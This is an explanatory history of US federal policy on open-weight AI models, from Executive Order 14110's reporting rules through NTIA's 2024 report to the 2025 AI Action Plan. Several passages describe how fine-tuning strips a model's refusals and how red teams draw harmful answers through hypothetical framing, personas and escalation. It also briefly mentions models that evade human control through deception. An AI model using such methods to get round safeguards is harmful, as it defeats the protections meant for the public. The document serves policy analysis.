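# US federal policy on open-weight AI models, from Executive Order 14110 to the AI Action Plan

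## Open weights and what Executive Order 14110 required

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not its code and training data are public. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety-test results to the government. It also ordered a study of what, if anything, to do about published weights. Federal policy changed direction under President Donald Trump, whose AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to publish weights. Federal testing of AI models continued under both presidents, which raises the questions of why the government wanted the tests and whether a bad result could have stopped a developer from releasing a model's weights.

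### What a developer gives away with the weights

Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a model weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs". Large language models have billions of weights. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, has 405 billion. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts text well, so the finished weights contain most of what the developer paid for. Anyone with the Llama files and enough hardware can run the same model that Meta has.

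Most leading AI companies sell access to their models instead of publishing the weights. The weights stay on the company's servers, and users send text in and get text back. The company can then screen questions and answers, keep logs, close the account of someone asking about nerve agents, and swap in a corrected model overnight. A developer that publishes weights gives up these controls. It can remove the files from its website, but copies on other people's machines will keep working, and a recall would require finding every copy.

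Users who run the weights themselves also control the safeguards. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model family, describes two kinds. The first is Llama Guard 3, a separate small model that filters the main model's inputs and outputs. On Meta's own benchmarks, it cut violations of the company's safety policies by 65% on average, but users can leave it out. The second is the main model's tendency to refuse some requests, which Meta trains into the model in a second stage, after it has learned from its main body of text. Users can undo this by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a small set of examples they choose, such as examples of a model complying with requests. With Llama, they can also skip fine-tuning, because Meta published the version from before the second stage. That version has not been trained to refuse, though it is clumsier because it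 has not been trained to follow instructions either.

### What the tests measure

Red-team testing is structured adversarial testing that looks for flaws and dangerous behaviour in an AI system. Much of it measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests. Meta's red team wrapped forbidden requests in hypothetical scenarios, gave the model a persona to play, or started with something harmless and escalated. The team found that long conversations generally drew out more harmful answers than single questions, and Meta used the findings to improve its safety training.

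A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could materially help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. One common design is the uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who do not. In the first of Meta's two uplift studies, 62 employees, half experienced in offensive security and half novices, attempted a simulated hacking challenge using only the internet. They then attempted a different challenge of similar difficulty using both the internet and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither group did significantly better with the model. Because everyone worked without the model first, practice alone should have improved their results in the second challenge, which makes the null result a little more convincing.

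In the second study, teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with Llama too. Specialists scored each stage of the plans, from acquiring the agent to delivering it, for accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and likelihood of success. Meta again found no significant uplift and concluded that release carried a low risk of adding to the threat from such weapons. The study scored written plans, so it provides little evidence about whether Llama would help with laboratory work.

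Tests of what a model can do matter more to a decision about publishing its weights than tests of what it refuses to do. A company that keeps its model on a server can fix a weakness its red team missed. Once the weights are public, a determined user can train the refusals out and still use the model's capabilities.

### What the order demanded

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Its central term, in section 3(k), is the "dual-use foundation model". Such a model learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works across a wide range of contexts. It also "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples:

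- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically;
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

The phrase "could be easily modified" extends the definition to models that do not show a capability as released but could be fine-tuned to show it. A closing sentence adds that models qualify "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards". Together, the two passages judge a model by what it could do without its safeguards, which a malicious user could remove if the weights were published. The definition covers both closed and open-weight models, though, and does not specify what "easily" means.

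Section 4.2(a) then gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The companies had to report, on an ongoing basis:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from physical and digital attack;
- who owned and possessed the weights, and how the company guarded them;
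- the results of red-team testing based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, along with any steps taken to meet safety objectives.

Until NIST issued its guidance, a company had to report the results of any red-team testing it had done on four subjects: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order therefore used "red-team testing" to include dangerous-capability evaluations.

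It is less clear whether companies had to run tests they would not otherwise have run. Twenty state attorneys general thought they did, in a letter that Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, quoted in his testimony to Congress, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). But the interim wording covers only testing "that the company has conducted". On a literal reading, a company that had never tested for biological weapons had no such results to send.

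The clause on possession fits open-weight models badly because it was written for weights that are kept secure. A company that had published its weights could only have answered that everyone possessed them, and nothing in the order made that answer unlawful. Section 4.2 only required companies to report information. It set no minimum test result and no waiting period between report and release, and it gave no agency the power to block a release, whatever the tests found. Section 4.4 came closest to such a power. It required the Secretary of Homeland Security to send the president recommendations for "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A worrying test result could have informed those recommendations or a later rule.

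### Who had to report

Nobody can tell whether a model meets section 3(k) without testing it, so the order based its reporting requirement on computing power, which a company could check in advance. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls computing power a proxy for a model's capabilities. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, companies had to report any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps), or more than 10²³ if the model learned primarily from biological sequence data such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report, and the threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days.

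Llama 3.1 405B, the leading US open-weight model of 2024, shows where the main threshold fell. A standard approximation, set out for instance in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments a model reads in training. The six comes from counting arithmetic. For each token the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations, and working out how to adjust the parameters costs about four more. Meta gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

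6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That matches the figure in Meta's paper and is 38% of the threshold. To reach the threshold, Meta would have had to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens, or a model of just over a trillion parameters on the same data.

Meta therefore publicly released a model that it rated as comparable to GPT-4, then among OpenAI's best-known systems, without triggering a report. It may still have owed the government reports on its computing clusters or on plans for a larger model. Someone who downloaded Llama and removed its refusals would have added very little to the total computation and owed no report. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as the kind of company that would have to disclose, and only for future large models. In a proposed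 rule in the Federal Register (2024), Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that the model threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". The model-reporting requirement would have applied to an open-weight developer only once it planned a training run about 2.6 times the size of Meta's largest.

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, so models would have reached it much sooner. *UberWeb* estimates that training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 15 trillion tokens took 7.2 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of 10²⁶. A model of the same size trained mainly on genetic sequences with the same amount of compute would have exceeded the biological threshold about seven times over. It would also have been smaller than the "tens of billions of parameters" in section 3(k), and the order does not resolve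 this mismatch.

### How far Commerce got

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that surveys the defence industry, was responsible for collecting the reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as building or planning potential dual-use foundation models. On 11 September it published a proposal in the Federal Register to make the reporting permanent. Each quarter, a company would notify BIS of any training run above 10²⁶ operations under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions on the subjects in the order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to declare would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting. BIS estimated that the reporting would take all new respondents a combined 5,000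 hours a year, and left the biological models to a separate survey.

In its announcement, BIS said the information was vital for ensuring that the models were reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and offered adversaries little scope for misuse. The proposal did not say what would happen if a company's answers showed otherwise, and it depended on companies describing their own models candidly. The think tank IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* also recommended a voluntary channel for reports from individual employees and third parties.

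The rule seems to have lapsed. Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and a mid-November copy of AGORA's database entry, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), lists it as not finalized. Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025. The federal government's *Regulatory Reform Report* for fiscal 2025 does not include the rule among Commerce's completed actions, either as final or as withdrawn. The January 2024 survey may well have been the only round of reporting.

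### Was this what the Defense Production Act was for?

By then the legal basis for Section 4.2 had drawn heavy criticism. The section relies on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that presidents typically use to make manufacturers fill government contracts first. At a hearing that the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability published as *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, asked, "What does this have to do with defense production?" She also worried that a government file on the country's largest AI projects would make a convenient target list for a foreign adversary.

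Chilson made the fullest case at the same hearing. He argued that the Act exists to get things produced, either by giving government orders priority or by paying for new capacity. The order did neither, and he thought its extra duties on large models would, if anything, discourage companies from building them. He also argued that Congress should write the rules for a whole industry, and it had dozens of AI bills before it at the time. Finally, he saw no emergency that justified using an emergency power, and the "ongoing" reports the order required had no end date. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota had made the same point about the missing emergency in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024), where the administration replied that the national security threat from AI warranted using the Act.

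BIS gave a better answer in its Federal Register proposal. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information from "any person" as needed to administer the law, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. BIS argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and security software already use AI and will need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive, so the government has to know who is building such models, how reliable they are, and whether an enemy could disable or steal them. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that Biden relied on the Act's information-gathering title and did not use its core powers of compulsion, which are far stronger. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in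 February 2026 to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms.

The objection that there was no emergency looks weak against section 705, because the passages BIS quotes do not require one. The objection about production is harder to dismiss. Chilson accepts that section 705 is the most relevant provision and that the government commonly uses it to assess the industrial base. But it is debatable whether a standing demand for bioweapons test results is still that kind of assessment, and BIS's argument weakens as it moves from whether the military can rely on a model to what a terrorist might do with one. Even on the reading most favorable to the government, section 705 only lets it collect information. The administration would have needed another law to stop a company from publishing its weights.

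### Testing by agreement, and a study

The government's own testing of models began with voluntary agreements. After the order, Commerce set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to develop tests and guidelines for advanced AI (the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025). On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would jointly research how to evaluate capabilities and risks, and the institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, and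 the announcement doesn't mention a right to delay a launch.

Both companies kept the weights of their leading models on their own servers, so they could still fix a model after launch if the institute found a problem late. Meta, which published its models' weights and could not recall them, was not part of the announcement. Testing before release matters most for such models, but in 2024 neither the reporting threshold nor these agreements covered the most prominent American one.

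The order addressed open-weight models in section 4.6. It said that widely available weights can bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", such as the removal of a model's safeguards. It gave Commerce 270 days to consult the public and send the president a report with policy recommendations. The consultation had to cover the dangers of fine-tuning, the benefits to research (including AI safety research), and possible "voluntary, regulatory, and international mechanisms" for managing both, so restrictions on publication were open for discussion. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency for communications and information policy, carried out the task. In July 2024 it advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not, for the time being, to restrict them.

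## The 2024 Commerce Department report: monitor, but do not restrict

NTIA opened its study on 26 February 2024 with a request for comment in the Federal Register (2024). The public had until 27 March to answer nine groups of questions. NTIA asked how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, which evaluations could show the risks of publishing a model's weights, and whether anyone could regain control of weights that were already public. It also asked whether the order's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would stay useful.

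The agency received 332 comments and held two public events. Commenters included Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and two smaller developers of open-weight models, EleutherAI and Stability AI. NTIA published its findings on 30 July 2024 in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that publishing a model's weights adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already pose. If an open-weight model gives instructions for making a poison that a search engine also returns, the marginal risk is close to zero. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues had set out a framework for measuring marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and many commenters urged NTIA to adopt the idea. Companies that publish weights, such as Meta, stood to benefit from a test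 that counts only added risk, but the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, also recommended it.

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions, and it applied the same conditions to benefits:

- the risk is greater when the weights are public than when they are not;
- it is greater than the risk from other technology, or from models too small for the order's definition (NTIA put the minimum at 10 billion parameters);
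- it comes from future models, over and above those already published, because no policy can recall weights.

The last condition could make a series of releases look safer than it is. If each model is slightly more dangerous than the one before, no single release adds much danger, though the whole series might. NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to publish another. It also recommended fixed danger thresholds, which would catch a gradual rise.

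### Applying the test

NTIA found that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with biological or chemical weapons than sources already on the internet. Meta's null result for Llama 3.1, published the same month, was consistent with this finding. NTIA added that having a design may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. It thought future models might be riskier, especially ones trained on confidential or carefully selected data about such weapons.

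NTIA discussed biological design tools separately because they might create new information, whereas chatbots mostly repeat what is already available. One of its examples was Evo, a model trained on DNA. The Johns Hopkins center reported that less than a month after Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The center concluded that when weights are public, a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous capability is "far from final". Evo has about 7 billion parameters, too few to count as a dual-use foundation model.

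The evidence on cyberattacks was mixed. Criminals may have used Meta's Llama 2 to help steal employees' login details, but free hacking tools already existed, and experienced hackers might keep using them. NTIA thought the largest near-term effect might be on phishing. Open-weight models also help defenders, because a company can run one on sensitive data without sharing it.

Sexual imagery was the clearest existing harm. People were using open-weight image generators to make child sexual abuse material and fake intimate pictures of real people, at little or no cost. A company that runs a closed image generator can block such requests more easily. Yet no open-weight image generator available at the time had more than 10 billion parameters, so a restriction on dual-use foundation models would not have covered any of them.

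NTIA also considered foreign governments. A hostile military could build on American weights, which would weaken the effect of US limits on chip exports. But countries that adopt American open-weight models have less reason to adopt a rival's. OpenAI told NTIA that keeping its model closed had helped it disrupt state-affiliated hackers using ChatGPT. NTIA also concluded from this case that adversaries may use closed models even when open-weight ones are available.

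The benefits were also hard to add up. Researchers without the money to train a large model can study an open-weight one, and outside auditors can check a developer's safety claims. Small firms can build products without depending on a supplier that might cut off their access. NTIA concluded that models were changing too quickly for it to determine whether the marginal risks outweighed the marginal benefits.

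### Three options

NTIA compared three policies. One was to restrict the publication of weights through a ban, export controls, licences or a staged release that widens access over time. Restrictions might keep dangerous biological models from amateurs and advanced models from hostile states. But they would slow research, including safety research, and might push talent and investment abroad. They would also do little about models published in other countries. Some commenters thought that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software.

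At the other extreme, the government could leave developers alone or promote openness with subsidies and procurement rules. That would put the smallest burden on developers, but officials would find it harder to anticipate new risks. If a published model created a new biological or cyber threat, anyone from a foreign state to an amateur could use the model.

NTIA chose the third policy, monitoring the models and building the capacity to respond. It found the evidence insufficient to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It acknowledged that monitoring could be expensive and intrusive and, if done badly, could waste money without reducing much risk. A fact sheet from NTIA (2024) sounded more favorable to open models, describing the recommendations as "in support of" making the key components of powerful models widely available. The advice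 against restrictions covered only "currently available systems".

### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA proposed a three-step procedure in its *Recommendations*. In the first step, the government would collect evidence by standardizing tests, supporting outside research and, where it has the authority, requiring audits of certain closed models. For each risk, it would choose indicators to watch, a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses.

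Second, it evaluates the evidence against those thresholds. This requires staff who understand the models and others who understand weapons, law or economics. NTIA acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

Third, the government acts if a risk crosses its threshold and the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefit. It could ban a model entirely, or let the public use it only on the developer's servers. It could also leave the weights unrestricted and instead, for example, control laboratory materials or improve filters for phishing emails.

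The appendix works through one risk, that AI might enable more people to make a weapon. Evaluators would test leading open and closed models, and specialists would judge how much training a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help and how easily that person can get the materials. These two judgments determine which cell of this grid applies. In the grid, "weights" means restricting both open weights and access to closed models of a given class, "materials" means restricting ingredients, and "fine-tuning" means controlling how customers retrain closed models.

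| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights or materials | Materials |
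| Specialist supplier, lightly regulated | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavily regulated | Weights | Weights | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Suppose a model enables someone with a specialized master's degree to make a weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions. The agency in charge would consider restricting either the materials or the models. If the law already regulated the materials heavily and an average person could still make the weapon, restricting the models would be the only option left.

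In this grid, a bad test result could lead the government to stop a developer from publishing weights, whereas under Executive Order 14110 it led to a report. But NTIA offered the grid as an illustration and said that specialists should write the real ones. The responsible agency could also ignore the options listed. NTIA did not examine in detail which laws would permit a restriction, though it mentioned export-control law and new legislation as possibilities. It noted that a restriction based on what a model can demonstrably do, such as evade human control, would face fewer legal challenges than one based on expression, so a test result could help the government defend a restriction in court.

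### The policymaking runway

A restriction has to come before a model's weights are published, so NTIA wanted the government to track what it called the policymaking runway, the time between when a capability appears in leading closed models and when it appears in open-weight ones. While closed models are ahead, officials can test them to learn what capabilities anyone may be able to download months or years later.

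The commenters disagreed about how long open-weight models take to catch up with leading closed models. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated about a year and a half. Unlearn.AI, a company, estimated six months to a year for models comparable to OpenAI's. Stability AI counted about eight months between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the open-weight Llama 2 70B, and thought the gap was closing. Meta said no general estimate was possible, and EleutherAI pointed out that open-weight development depends on funding that a few wealthy backers could withdraw at any time.

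The runway also explains why it made sense for the AI Safety Institute to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models, as it arranged to do a month later. Those tests could give early warning of capabilities that open-weight models would reach next, unless an open-weight model reached them first.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended that the government set criteria for which models should be tested before developers publish their weights, and that the results be made public as far as possible. NTIA did not propose the criteria itself, and the recommendation does not specify who would run the tests or whether developers would have to wait for the results before publishing.

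### Why parameter counts date quickly

The criteria would need a better measure than size. The order's definition starts at "tens of billions of parameters", and NTIA showed how soon that figure became outdated. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in April 2024, has 8 billion parameters and falls outside the definition, but it beat the older Llama 2 70B, which meets the size requirement, on a number of benchmarks. NTIA's source was a blog post, so the comparison is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

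Training data explains much of the result. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on about 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion. By the approximation used earlier, training the larger model took 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ operations, and training the smaller one took roughly 7.2 × 10²³. The larger model has almost nine times as many parameters but used only slightly more computing power, so computing power is the better guide in this case.

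A threshold based on computing power also becomes outdated as training methods improve. NTIA cited an AI industry rule of thumb that the cost of training a model of a given capability falls by three quarters each year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.6 million in three years. NTIA recognized that this could justify either a broader or a narrower threshold. Small models will become more dangerous, which is a reason to include more of them, but so many people will be able to train one that a broad rule may be impossible to enforce. NTIA suggested using computing power as a first filter and then considering other factors, including the training data, how many people use the model and how it performs in tests.

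### Can the government wait for evidence?

Critics of openness objected that a government that waits for proof of harm may get it only when the weights are already on thousands of computers. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, told NTIA that publication is irreversible and that monitoring a model afterwards is difficult. Safeguards offer little protection, since researchers had removed those of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200. NTIA conceded much of this, writing that without better research and monitoring, evidence that would justify a restriction "might arise only after" developers had released the models.

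Defenders of openness, including the code-hosting company GitHub, replied that the evidence did not support restrictions. Databricks, which publishes its own models, argued that the benefits substantially outweighed the marginal risks even for the most advanced models. NTIA added that a ban would cut off evidence, because outside researchers learn about AI by examining published weights. This argument is strong for research on safeguards and on how people misuse models, but weaker for judging whether the next model will be dangerous, since by NTIA's own account, studies of published models reveal relatively little about future ones.

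Testing closed models partly solves the problem, because it can produce evidence before an equivalent open-weight model exists. But the government has to finish the tests, agree on a threshold, find legal authority and write a rule before that model appears. Commerce took more than ten months after Executive Order 14110 just to propose a permanent reporting rule, and the shorter estimates of the lag between closed models and their open-weight equivalents were six to eight months. On those figures, monitoring could have worked only if officials had prepared the thresholds and legal powers in advance.

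NTIA did not set any thresholds for danger, and left that work to other agencies. The order's own numerical thresholds measured only computing power.

### The export rule that exempted published weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, Commerce published its AI diffusion rule in the Federal Register. The rule controlled exports of advanced chips and of the weights of certain advanced closed models, but exempted open-weight models. Its controls on model weights were the first, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that a company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever the destination.

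A second exemption could raise the threshold. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* reports that the rule did not control any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, was too small to raise the threshold. But if the most advanced published model had been trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models trained with fewer would have been exempt too. Companies could decide for themselves whether a model qualified, using technical opinions from the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to rule.

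The moving threshold follows the logic of marginal risk, since there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download one trained with more computing power. The exemption for published weights is harder to reconcile with BIS's reasons for the rule, which included the risk that more people could get help with chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. A company that needed a licence to move its weights to an overseas data centre could have published them without one. The exemption made more sense when open-weight models were less advanced than closed ones, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* notes they historically had been.

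Companies never had to comply. On 13 May 2025, two days before the requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS told its officers not to enforce the rule, and promised a regulation to formally rescind it and, later, a replacement.

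## The revocation and the July 2025 AI Action Plan

### Two orders in four days

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office and just under fifteen months after Biden signed it. He did so through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Its opening section criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate rules but does not mention AI, so the order gives no specific reason for ending the reports on safety tests.

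Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave the reason three days later. It made "America's global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy and called some existing AI policies barriers to innovation. Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever might obstruct the new aim. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions. The same advisers had 180 days to write an action plan. Neither this order nor the one revoking Biden's mentions model weights.

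The revocation ended the duty to report large training runs, red-team results and computing clusters. It withdrew the instruction behind Commerce's proposal for permanent quarterly reports, although the Defense Production Act remains in force and a later president could try the same approach. The revocation also ended Biden's instruction to Commerce to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models.

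Neither of Trump's orders abolished the AI Safety Institute, so it remained in place, as did its voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NTIA's report stayed on the record, but it was only advisory. The AI diffusion rule relied on export-control law rather than Biden's order, so the administration had to deal with it separately in May.

### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the announcement left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. On 3 June, the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the final name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which dropped the word "safety". In the statement, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of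 national security".

CAISI stayed inside NIST. Its mission includes making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The statement tells it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These examples leave out models that evade human control, a danger that Executive Order 14110 had also listed. CAISI also has to assess adversaries' AI systems, look for backdoors in them (hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input), and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

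Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, who welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. The work with American developers supports the first view because it remained voluntary, while the tasks concerning foreign rivals and regulators support Carvao's.

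The centre's name has since changed again. Its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives almost the same mission, with "SI" in place of "AI". The change probably follows from an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 and the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term. NIST still uses "CAISI" for assessments that the centre completed under its earlier name.

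### Why the administration came to favour open models

On the day Trump revoked Biden's order, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons through a problem at length before answering. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, a leading closed model, on several mathematics and coding tests. Shares in American chip companies fell sharply a week later, and Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

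NTIA had warned in 2024 that American restrictions would do little about models published elsewhere. The leading open-weight model was American at the time, so the warning was partly about the future. After DeepSeek released R1, anyone who wanted a strong open-weight reasoning model could get one from China.

The administration concluded from R1 that the United States needed strong open models of its own. VentureBeat's *Why open-source AI became an American national priority* describes open-source AI as having become a key part of the strategy for beating China. R1 could also have been a reason to want American companies to publish less, if Chinese developers were learning from their work. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reports that some members of the administration had this worry, and calls the plan's support for open models unexpected.

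On the day it published the action plan, the White House also issued *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025), which aims to have American AI technologies, standards and governance models adopted worldwide. Open weights suit that aim because a foreign company or ministry can adopt an American model without depending on an American company's servers.

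Developers argued for openness too. The plan drew on more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee (2026). Meta warned in its comment that export controls on open models would let Chinese companies set the standard, though it had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, asked the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute and to test both American and foreign models for national security risks. The plan contains something close to each request, but that does not prove that either comment was the reason.

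### The plan's case for open models

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Its section on open-source and open-weight models begins by listing three benefits. Start-ups can use such models flexibly without depending on a closed provider. Businesses and governments can use them on sensitive data they cannot send to an outside company. Academics can run rigorous experiments that require access to a model's weights and training data.

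All three benefits resemble ones in NTIA's report. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models*, a commentary on the section, describes the benefit to research as the most interesting, because access to strong and transparent models affects how fast the whole field progresses. But open-weight models often come without their training data. A hospital or start-up can get most of what it needs from an open-weight release, while a scientist studying how training data shapes a model's behaviour may still lack the necessary data.

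The White House then argues that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in parts of business and academic research. As with other software, once a company has built products around a model and trained its staff to use it, switching to another is costly, so the next version from the same developer has an advantage. The White House also wants these models to be "founded on American values", which is harder to guarantee because users can train out a model's political outlook, just as they can train out its refusals.

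The AI Action Plan describes publication as "fundamentally up to the developer". This was already true in practice under Biden, though his order had left restrictions open for discussion. Because the new wording is a policy statement in a list of recommendations, it gives developers no legal right to publish, and a later administration could drop it without congressional approval.

### Five recommended actions

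None of the section's five recommended actions changes the rules on publishing weights. The White House proposed to:

- help build a financial market for computing power, so that start-ups and academics can buy large amounts without signing long contracts with cloud companies;
- work with technology companies to give researchers more computing power, models and data through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal pilot programme;
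- prepare NAIRR for lasting operation;
- publish a new national strategy for AI research and development;
- have NTIA bring interested parties together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

These would lower the cost of building and using open models. The section does not offer to pay for a large open model or protect developers from lawsuits over misuse. FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide 'geostrategic value,' Trump AI plan says* (2025) points out that it also omits federal purchasing. Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, had argued in 2023 that procurement rules could create a market for open-source technology. Whitney McNamara of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies told FedScoop that the government had not yet tapped the potential of open-source AI. But she added that proprietary software is appropriate in many cases, so the plan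 was the wrong place to be overly prescriptive.

The clearest follow-through was in research. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and the chip company Nvidia committed $152 million to a project led by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI to build open models for science. The funding went further than the recommendation on NAIRR because it paid for the models themselves. The foundation also invited bids to run a permanent NAIRR operations centre. The White House science office had begun collecting comments on the research strategy before the plan appeared, but it is less clear how far the strategy has progressed since.

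The market for computing power and the NTIA meetings are harder to assess, since companies may develop such a market for their own reasons and small businesses may adopt open models for their low cost. In January 2026 the House Science Committee was still asking how the science office was coordinating the plan's implementation across agencies. A March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) lists the adoption of American AI at home and abroad among CAISI's areas of focus, without singling out open models.

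### What the plan wants evaluations for

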